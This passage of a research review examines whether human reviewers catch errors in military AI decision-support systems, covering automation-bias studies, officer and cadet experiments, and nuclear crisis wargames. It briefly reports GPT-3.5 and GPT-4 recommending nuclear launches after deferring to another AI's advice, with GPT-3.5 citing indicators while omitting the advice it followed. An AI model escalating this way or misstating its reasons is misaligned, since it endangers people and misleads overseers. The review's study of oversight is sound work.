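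Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each study by degree of automation and tested whether results rose or fell with rank. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (results always fall as automation increases) to +1 (they always rise). Routine performance tended to improve with more automation, with an average tau of +0.51 across 16 studies. Nine studies measured performance after the automation broke down completely and people returned to manual work. In those, performance tended to be worse the more automated the system had been, with an average of −0.34. Situation awareness also tended to decline with more automation (−0.29).

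The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Many military decision-support systems sit on this boundary, which separates plotting possible targets on a map from the riskier step of recommending which one to strike.

Tau measures how consistently results move in one direction, not how far they move. An average of −0.34 could therefore reflect anything from a half-second delay to a catastrophe.

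Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of nuclear plants, raise a more basic objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used participants other than students, and two of those four used military personnel whose expertise matched the task only partly or not at all. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment to these four. In it, licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not affect routine performance or workload, and it improved situation awareness, the opposite of the trend in the meta-analysis. The average tau for routine performance across the five studies is close to zero, because one study found a strong benefit, one found strong harm and three found no effect.

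In their view, the trade-off holds for tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but the evidence does not show that it holds for complex work. They also report that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in ways that do not fit a single scale.

This evidence is a strong challenge to the claim that automation helps in routine work, but a much weaker one to the claim that it does harm when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison of five studies lists a result for the return to manual control in only one, which tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. It lists no such result for the nuclear experiment. Professionals may well avoid the harm that students suffer when automation fails, but one null result is weak evidence for that, and a human fallback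 depends on how people perform after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to an article by David Kaber, who also doubted the evidence but wanted to refine the levels rather than abandon them, because designers had no better tool. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model and argued that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. This answers the question of whether designers can use the model, but following up the nuclear results requires an experiment in which the automation fails in a full-scope simulator and licensed crews have to carry on without it.

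### Taking back the wheel

Ordinary drivers now have to take over from automation in cars. Researchers can time how long a driver needs, after a warning, to put hands on the wheel or a foot on the brake. That interval matters because a car at motorway speed travels about 90 metres in three seconds, but it measures only the physical part of the takeover. The driver still has to steer properly and work out where the other cars are and why the automation could not continue driving.

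According to *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in the Stanford Daily, Stanford research found that people who resume control of a car need a measurable period of readjustment before they steer safely. Bainbridge's analysis of plant operators suggests that this is because drivers have lost their fine sense of how the car responds, and at first cannot tell a fault in the car from an error in their own steering.

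A driver's understanding of the road can lag further behind, depending on what the driver was doing beforehand. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concludes that automation can improve situation awareness when drivers are motivated or instructed to look for things around them, because it frees their attention. If they turn to other tasks, they are less aware than in manual driving. The effect is stronger in highly automated cars because their drivers can do other things, whereas adaptive cruise control still requires drivers to watch the road.

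More recent research has not settled how drivers use the freedom they get from partial automation, in which the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies find poor levels of mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. They also report that only some studies find a marked increase in glances away from the road.

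Manufacturers use safeguards to try to keep drivers engaged, but Gupta notes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated these safeguards acceptable in only one of 14 partial automation systems. Even a good safeguard can check only where the driver's hands are or where the eyes point. Similarly, when a drone pilot takes over from the autopilot, the control system can log when manual control began but not when the pilot understood the situation. A test that stops timing when manual control begins will therefore make the fallback look faster than it is.

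### People and AI against the better of the two

Most of the experiments so far involved simple automation. A newer and much larger body of work covers AI systems that classify images, predict outcomes or give advice. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred of these studies in a 2024 meta-analysis, and *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. By that comparison, performance fell in tasks that required a decision and rose in tasks that required people to create something. It also fell when the AI alone was better than the people alone, and rose otherwise.

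A human-AI combination can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than people alone. But when the AI is the better partner, a human fallback has to pass the comparison with the AI alone. On that comparison, adding a person made the result worse on average, as the reliability model predicts for a reviewer with fixed skills and an accurate machine.

Wilson and colleagues' result concerns the gap between the human-AI combination and the AI alone. That gap can widen while both improve, so the result does not show that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, as they infer. In the earlier example, the reviewer did harm only with the better machine, yet total error was still lower than with the worse one. For a better machine to produce a worse overall result, people would have to become much less careful as it improved. The complacency experiments make that conceivable,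 but it has to be measured separately.

The average also does not settle what to do about weapons, because researchers usually count all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they do. Headquarters work also includes both decisions and creative tasks, since choosing a target is a decision and drafting a plan is closer to creative work. The same AI system might therefore help a staff with planning but make its decisions about approving strikes worse.

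Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" ask for evidence that the human has any effect. This is sound advice for readers of military policy too.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

Unlike a gauge or a classifier, a chatbot gives fluent reasons for its answers, and those reasons can be as polished when it is wrong as when it is right. Gupta reports an experiment from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in which people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. The catch rate was therefore about 25%, lower than the 35% at which Skitka's students resisted wrong instructions. The two tasks differ too much for the gap to mean a great deal, but people clearly still follow wrong automated advice when the newer technology gives it.

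The assistant also made people more confident in their answers, even when it had misled them. This undermines a common safeguard, in which staff refer a case to someone more senior when they feel unsure. If a wrong recommendation makes reviewers more certain, they are less likely to refer a case that needs a second look.

A 30-second time limit made people even more likely to follow the faulty AI instead of overriding it, roughly tripling the odds. If people without the limit followed the wrong advice about 75% of the time, their odds were three to one, and tripling them gives nine to one, or 90%. The limit would then have cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from about 25% to about 10%, a large loss for any fallback that depends on quick approval.

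Gupta uses these findings to argue that a human signature on a strike does not amount to human control. The experiment lends this some support, but its participants were ordinary users of an AI assistant, not officers trained to question a source. It also covers only wrong answers, and without the rate for correct ones, it cannot show how much judgment participants exercised.

### What carries over to command posts

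The mechanism requires only a busy person and a machine that is usually right, and command posts have plenty of both. Skitka mentions a companion study in which two-person crews of pilots made the same errors as students. Michael Hay, a research psychologist for the US Army, describes another NASA experiment in an article for the Modern War Institute. Flight crews with electronic checklists followed wrong automated cues more often than crews with paper ones, and they talked less before deciding. Headquarters staff rely on that kind of talk to reveal contradictions between what the intelligence officer knows and what the operations officer plans.

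Expertise gives only partial protection. Wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the wrong suggestions. In at least one study, however, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

Catch rates in military settings could be higher or lower than those in the laboratory. Skitka's students had gauges that were always accurate, and they knew it. Officers often have no such reference, or have one that draws on the same sensors as the software, so they should find errors harder to catch. Planted faults are also more frequent than the errors of a good military system, which probably inflates the laboratory catch rates. But officers train for longer, work in teams with defined roles and have far more at stake than students earning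 course credit. Some also have hours rather than seconds to decide. Nobody can say in advance which differences will matter more, and the answer may well vary between an air defence crew and a planning staff.

In the Modern War Institute article, Hay argues on these grounds that the Army cannot assume civilian findings will hold in battle and must produce its own evidence. Hay wants experiments at combat training centres that vary fatigue, stress and tempo and compare ways of presenting a recommendation, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. Civilian laboratories can rarely keep people awake for days or degrade their communications, so it is reasonable for the Army to run these experiments itself.

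None of these experiments included an enemy. The experimenters planted faults at set points, whereas an opponent who understands complacency can behave predictably for weeks and then deceive the system when its operators are busiest.

The software is also changing. In June 2026, the US defence department launched Agent Network, a programme whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that such agents weaken assumptions that testers rely on. An agent chooses its own sources and tools, retains memory between sessions and may delegate work to other agents. This makes it harder for operators to understand accurately how the system behaves, and it gives them more activity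 to supervise with less time to intervene.

The classic experiments avoided these difficulties because the experimenter fixed the machine's reliability in advance. Even in the complacency study, the routine that alternated between two reliability rates followed a schedule. Richard and colleagues leave the supervision of agents for later research, partly because judging whether an operator relies too much on a system requires knowing how well the system performs. A headquarters that measures how well its officers supervise an agent would have to repeat the measurement after the agent's memory or tools changed.

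## Experiments with soldiers and cadets who receive AI advice

Researchers have run only a few controlled experiments in which military personnel receive advice from an AI system or something presented as one. The participants mostly resisted the advice, whereas Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Some of this difference comes from the choice of tasks and the way errors were counted.

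### The aircraft-identification task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with parts of the picture obscured.

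After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

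Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to depend on their background in it, which they defined as a mixture of factual knowledge, familiarity from reading or hearing about AI, and experience of using it. They predicted that people with no background would distrust AI. People with a little would rely on it too much, because they know enough to feel that they understand it but too little to recognise its limits, and people with a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves. The results fitted this pattern. People with the least background were slightly averse to AI, while over-reliance appeared at fairly low levels of background and levelled off at the highest levels.

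If the curve reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers worse at supervising it, by turning mild distrust into unfounded confidence. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background and did not change it, so other differences between experienced and inexperienced people may explain the curve.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 of them with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% of those invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

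The main analysis of errors covers only the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves. The results use several denominators:

| Measure | Trials counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | All trials with advice, from AI or a human | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
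| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | Easier trials with wrong AI advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows describe the same behaviour, but the second divides by all trials with AI advice. This roughly halves the rate, because the advice was wrong about half the time. The third row is more useful here because it shows how often people gave way when the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and trust in AI. Cadets gave way less than half as often as civilians, although their rate is based on no more than 20 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

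Cadets may have caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following wrong advice only if they changed their answer to match it. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, the error went uncaught but did not count as automation bias. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. If their first answers in the main trials were as accurate as in practice, cadets caught about 69% of the AI's errors and civilians about 34%.

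The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Each cadet had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it must cover nearly all of them, including those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. About half of the 516 trials had correct advice, and the analysis counts that advice as rejected in 229 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Most likely, cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the AI agree were counted as rejecting its advice because their answer stayed the same.

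If so, the near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are poor evidence about algorithm aversion in either group. They also cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from people's confidence in their first answer.

### What made the cadets different

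Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and 33 of the 236 cadets answered both of the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 adults in the original study. But the study did not randomly assign cadets to training and had no comparison group of untrained cadets.

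The paper's regression gives little support to the training explanation. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on AI background, but background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and neither did practice accuracy, trust in AI, age or sex. The only significant predictor was belonging to the West Point group, which also differed from the civilians in selection, motivation and nationality. A linear estimate could miss a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study, but even then the regression would not show that more AI knowledge protected the cadets.

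Skill at the task could also explain the result, because people who recognise the aircraft have less reason to change their minds. Adjusting for practice accuracy only partly rules this out, because five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, and Kahn and colleagues accept that the cadets' higher AI scores partly reflect greater exposure to AI tools since then. They argue that the comparison is still valid because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about people's ability to do the task, but their willingness to trust an AI adviser may well have changed over those years.

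Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), therefore goes beyond the evidence. Horowitz was more careful in the article, saying that the result suggests such training could be effective and that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Cadets also responded more than civilians to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment advice from a "tested" source was just as likely to be wrong. The cadets acted on assurances about testing, which is useful in a headquarters if the assurances are accurate but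 a weakness if the tests took place under conditions unlike those of the battle.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The largest military study tested the approval of strikes, which is much closer to the decisions that worry critics of military AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of the interface of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel and strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

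The University of Haifa project description *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an experiment in which participants would assess target intelligence from either an AI tool or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because an AI tool has limitations and is harder to hold accountable.

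Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* by Shereshevsky (2026), one of the investigators. More detailed information eliminated this gap. Shereshevsky does not say how large the gap was, and a sample of this size can yield strong evidence for a modest difference.

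Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, and argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim that officers rubber-stamp AI targets so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But comparing approval rates for two sources cannot show that people scrutinise either of them enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that officers approve 95% of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 85% of those proposed by an AI system, when only 60% of each are justified. The officers would show an aversion to AI relative to humans but would still approve far too many of its targets. The result is therefore compatible with disputed press reports that Israeli officers approved targets from the Lavender system within seconds.

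A lower approval rate for AI-recommended targets is not necessarily a mistake. An officer who hesitates over an AI recommendation when many civilians are nearby may be giving proper weight to the harm an error would cause. Researchers would have to compare participants' willingness to approve with the correct decision in each scenario to tell whether they were too cautious.

### Australian trainee officers and AI labels

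In an Australian experiment, the researchers did define a correct decision in advance. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken et al.) describes sessions with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. In 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared near those colleagues, and the trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. The orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

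In one set of clips, the stranger held a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other set, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect on-screen labels that imitated image-recognition software. Dobos and colleagues found that neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly.

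The null result makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to matter on a battlefield. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, but the researchers divided these among four statistical models, one for each combination of two sets of clips and two levels of picture quality. The most precise estimates of the labels' effect come from the rifle-or-camera clips at higher resolution. In that model, the chance of a correct decision in a typical clip is about 70%, and the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have lowered it to about 61% or raised it to about 78%.

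Trainees decided correctly about 95% of the time in a typical gun-or-phone clip, so even perfect labels could hardly have improved their accuracy.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. They also note that their warning that labels could be wrong may have led some participants to disregard all the labels. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues on the same experiments, limits the finding to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel confident in what they see.

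The trainees may well have felt confident, but they often misjudged what they saw. The model's coefficients imply that, in the higher-resolution clips, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera, which means they shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label could have helped a lot in the camera clips. However, the published model estimates a single effect of labels across rifle and camera clips, so a benefit confined to the camera clips would be diluted. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that some of the ethical concern about such software is premature. The camera results suggest a different concern, that soldiers will ignore software that could have stopped them from shooting a civilian.

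### What aviators report and what they do

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) is a US Army study of 17 active-duty aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials on a flight-task simulator, they simultaneously monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources. They could hand any of these tasks to automation on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance dropped.

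The automation was about 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others, but this made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. The experiment had so few people and such short trials that it could have missed a moderate difference. But the level of reliability also made little difference in the complacency experiment. People may need much more time, or clearer feedback, to adjust to how reliable a machine is.

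Ranes and colleagues also asked the aviators how much they trusted automation in general and, after each trial, how much they trusted this system. Those with more general trust reported more trust in the system, but neither kind of trust predicted how long they used it. Use depended more on the task and the workload. Aviators were more likely to delegate target tracking and resource management than the other two tasks, and more likely to accept a prompt when they were busy. The more they used the automation, the better they scored, though they did not feel that their workload was lower.

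This gap between attitudes and behaviour limits what surveys of military opinion can show. Lushenko, of the US Army War College, found experimentally that military trust in AI for strategic-level deliberations depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. This helps explain what military personnel want from such a system, but not whether they would notice its mistakes. In the West Point study, cadets and civilians had almost the same average scores for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often.

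### Why the results differ

The military participants resisted advice partly because many of them could see the evidence for themselves. The Australian trainees watched the stranger directly, and the analysis of West Point errors excludes the harder trials, in which one of the aircraft's three features was completely hidden. The 8.3% error rate therefore applies when a person can verify the advice. An officer who receives a ranked list of targets from several merged databases is often less able to do so, as in the excluded trials. The Israeli result also suggests that access to information matters, because participants no longer preferred human analysts when they could see more detail.

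But people who are able to check advice may still not do so when they are busy. Skitka's students could have checked the wrong instructions against their gauges, but they also had a flight task to perform, whereas the cadets and trainee officers had only one thing to do at a time. The aviators were more willing to accept prompts when busy, which is consistent with this, although accepting help with a task differs from accepting a wrong answer.

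The cadets probably also benefited from answering before they saw the advice, because the advice could not shape their first impression. Most decision-support systems present the recommendation first. To get the same benefit, an armed force would have to make officers assess a target before the software showed its own assessment, which would take more time.

The experiments also differ greatly in how often the advice was wrong. In the aircraft task it was wrong about half the time, which makes it worthless for a choice between two options, so the best policy was to ignore it. Participants did not know the error rate, but anyone who checked carefully would have seen many mistakes. The Australian trainees had an explicit warning. Skitka's aid gave a wrong instruction for only six events in 100, and a good military system should be wrong less often.

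Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors of this kind when automation's accuracy was constant and high than when it varied. They infer that higher accuracy increases automation bias. But that comparison changes both the level of accuracy and its constancy. The complacency experiment separated the two and found that only constancy mattered. Nobody has run the test that would settle this for soldiers, which would give them advice that is wrong once in a hundred cases over weeks of routine duty.

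Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious towards AI, at least when they are deciding whether to strike. In the Israeli experiments, aversion to AI was greatest when collateral damage would be high and refusing the strike would spare bystanders. This finding may not carry over to air defence, where refusing to act could leave bystanders or the crew exposed to an incoming missile, so high stakes do not clearly favour either choice.

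The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of time pressure. A 30-second limit made ordinary users in the Wharton experiment much more likely to follow a faulty AI, but none of the military experiments isolated how time pressure affects the way people treat advice. The aircraft task limited viewing time to a few seconds, but Kahn and colleagues do not separate the effect of the shorter limit from that of the obscured pictures.

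### Less automation bias can still mean a poor fallback

Someone who never takes a machine's advice has no automation bias but can still make the results worse. If a cadet with the average practice accuracy of 77% always kept their own first answer, the error formula implies that they would catch 77% of the machine's errors and overrule 23% of its right answers. The results would then be worse than the machine's alone whenever the machine erred less than 23% of the time.

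Some of the cadets' advantage may come from a general reluctance to change their answers. They changed their answers about 40% less often than civilians across all trials with advice, and somewhat more than 50% less often after wrong AI advice. The larger gap after wrong AI advice suggests that cadets had some ability to tell good advice from bad, although the 40% figure also includes harder trials and trials with human advisers.

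The cadets were probably a better fallback than civilians mainly because they were better at identifying aircraft. On the rough estimates above, they caught 35 percentage points more of the AI's errors. About 25 of those points came from more accurate first answers and about ten from greater resistance to wrong advice. An armed force that wants people to catch a machine's errors may therefore gain more from teaching them to do the task without the machine than from lectures about automation bias. This fits Bainbridge's argument for regular manual practice.

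The experiments also tested only one of the two forms of automation bias. Participants in the aircraft task could revise an answer only if they had received advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors. A cadet who is good at rejecting a wrong identification may be no better than anyone else at noticing an aircraft that the system never flagged.

Reducing algorithm aversion can also lead officers to approve more wrong recommendations. In an invented example, an AI system recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrong. Officers approve 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, so the force carries out 30 wrong strikes and loses 270 valid targets to wrongful overrides. The designers then add explanations that make every recommendation more persuasive, and both approval rates rise by 15 percentage points. The force now loses only 135 valid targets but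 carries out 45 wrong strikes. With 135 fewer lost targets and 15 more wrong strikes, total harm falls only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a lost target.

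## Crisis simulations, wargames and command exercises

An experiment that shows one officer one recommendation leaves out much of what makes a crisis dangerous. In a real crisis, the enemy reacts, and may mistake a precaution for preparation for an attack. Staff members talk each other into decisions, and early mistakes limit later choices. Simulations include some of these features. In a wargame, people play the sides in a conflict and deal with the results of their moves. In a command exercise, military personnel do something close to their normal work in a fictional war.

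Players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder or less attentive than real commanders. Simulations are also hard to repeat. An ordinary wargame runs once, so nobody can tell whether a new technology or the players' personalities caused the outcome. The political scientist Lin-Greenberg, writing in War on the Rocks, described a remedy called the experimental wargame, which compares nearly identical games that differ in one factor. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports on an example from 2017, in which 28 people with military experience formed seven teams and responded to the downing of an aircraft. Three teams heard that its four crew members had died, and all three approved strikes. The other four teams heard that it was a drone and were much more restrained.

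In this kind of design, each team counts as one observation. Even if no drone team had approved a strike, a split that clean would occur by chance once in 35 times. If each game contained one machine error, measuring the share of errors caught to within ten percentage points would take more than 90 games.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

Online experiments can include more people by giving up the interaction. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises a 2024 undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

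Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment presented as the output of a language model trained on military data, though Tao controlled its content. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. One group had received sensible AI advice in all four earlier crises, while the other had seen the AI make one glaring mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

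| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI advice with a reliable record | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI advice after one earlier failure | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

The counts are worked out from the percentages in Tao's summary and are the only ones that match both those percentages and the total of 113. Because there were so few launches, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the first two groups runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

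The advice seems to have worked by changing people's beliefs about the danger. People who had received consistently reliable assessments raised their estimates of the risk, and participants generally launched once they put the chance of an enemy attack above about 61%.

Tao compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, and found that the advice can impair the judgment of the person who is supposed to check it. But a system that carried out its own recommendation would have launched every time, whereas even the most trusting group stopped the strike in 24 of 35 cases. That catch rate is useful for many purposes but dangerously low for nuclear weapons.

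The experiment's main weakness, which Tao acknowledges, is that no group received the same advice from a human. A respected intelligence analyst who had been right four times might have misled people just as badly. In that case the finding would be about trust in any adviser with a good record, and replacing the machine with an analyst would not help. This is a serious possibility, because the Israeli officers preferred human intelligence to AI recommendations.

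Participants who refused to launch in the fifth crisis may have weighed the evidence, or they may have merely stopped listening to the AI after its earlier failure. The crisis was a false alarm, so refusing was right either way, and their choice doesn't show which they did. Some loss of trust was also reasonable, since the AI had got one crisis in four badly wrong. But if instructors staged such a failure with a system that errs once in a thousand cases, operators might learn to dismiss true warnings. Testing this would require another group that saw the failure and then faced a correct warning.

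Two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao suggests that real leaders might try harder and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress, and a system that had performed well for years might show them thousands of indicators they could not read themselves.

Tao also gave the crises to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. After reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the indicators as its reason and did not mention the advice. These results are from 2024 and the models are now far out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But they illustrate how a second AI could fail as a check on the first if it reads the first one's output, which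 is why Tao recommends running such systems separately. Researchers have since continued to use AI models as players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, and argue that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

### When the other side reacts

Tao's participants could only launch or hold back, whereas a real leader who doubted the warning might put nuclear forces on alert as a compromise. Tao points out that the opponent could see this as hostile and put its own forces on alert, which would seem to confirm the original warning. The machine's error would then have made the crisis worse even though the leader rejected its recommendation.

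The think tank RAND ran a simulation with a live opponent for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could choose how much their military systems did without a human decision, and they used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

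Because the players chose the settings themselves, the game cannot isolate the effect of having a person in the decision. A team that is ready to fight may give its machines more freedom and also escalate, without the first causing the second. RAND called the report exploratory, and its most useful contribution here is a hypothesis that laboratory studies could not have produced. If commanders can send the enemy a signal by changing the degree of human involvement, they may remove the human fallback for that reason, even when it is good at catching errors.

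The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This may be partly because teams in the drone experiment were more willing to retaliate when airmen died than when a drone was lost. But this is not evidence that a human fallback deters anyone, because the airmen mattered as casualties, regardless of who was making the decisions. A drone may have a remote pilot who approves every shot, and a crewed ship may have guns that fire automatically.

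The wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) came closer to varying the fallback itself. In an early version, 107 national security experts played through a fictional US-China crisis. The experimenters gave them an AI weapon that either fired automatically or only selected targets, and also varied its accuracy and its crew's training. In the script, the weapon then misfired and caused casualties. Players had to respond to this planned failure but had no chance to prevent it. This design can test whether a country reacts differently to an accident when a person was involved in firing, but not whether that person makes the accident less likely.

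An enemy can also attack the fallback directly. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran wargames with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a cyber exploit, a hidden way to break into the opponent's nuclear command system. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that many players who could use an exploit did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

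Those figures describe the side holding the exploit, but the games also covered the side that fears an exploit. A government that may lose contact with its nuclear forces can delegate launch authority to lower commanders in advance or automate the launch. Either would make retaliation more certain if communications failed, but would also make it harder for the national leadership to stop a mistaken launch. The pressure to give up a fallback that depends on a working link between a leader and the weapons is therefore greatest during a crisis, when the fallback is needed most.

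### Staffs that plan with AI

Most military AI advises planners, who have longer to think than a nuclear warning crew but can still fixate on a bad answer. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI, but the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as it was allowed to.

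The resulting plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, and one of them still deferred to Donovan, reasoning that the machine had said the plan was fine. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to adjust the plan. The human check eventually worked, and someone looking only at final decisions might count it as a success. A test of planning staffs would also need to record how long an error goes uncorrected and how much other work people base on it.

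In another War College exercise that month, army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so in this case people did moderate its advice. But nobody considered Taiwan until the lead facilitator brought it up at the end, and Donovan had not suggested it either.

One omission by a 2024 model is too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's claim that generative AI is by design unable to reason about situations without precedent, and the students had missed the same thing. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the students and the model may well have made the same omission because they used the same source material. The facilitator, by contrast, had watched earlier classes do the exercise and could compare this one with them.

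Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. They recommend that planners break AI models in training before using them in operations. Tao's experiment gives this advice some support, because a single failure changed how people treated the machine.

### The US Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has run a more systematic series of exercises, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each exercise, industry and military teams spend about two weeks building software tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

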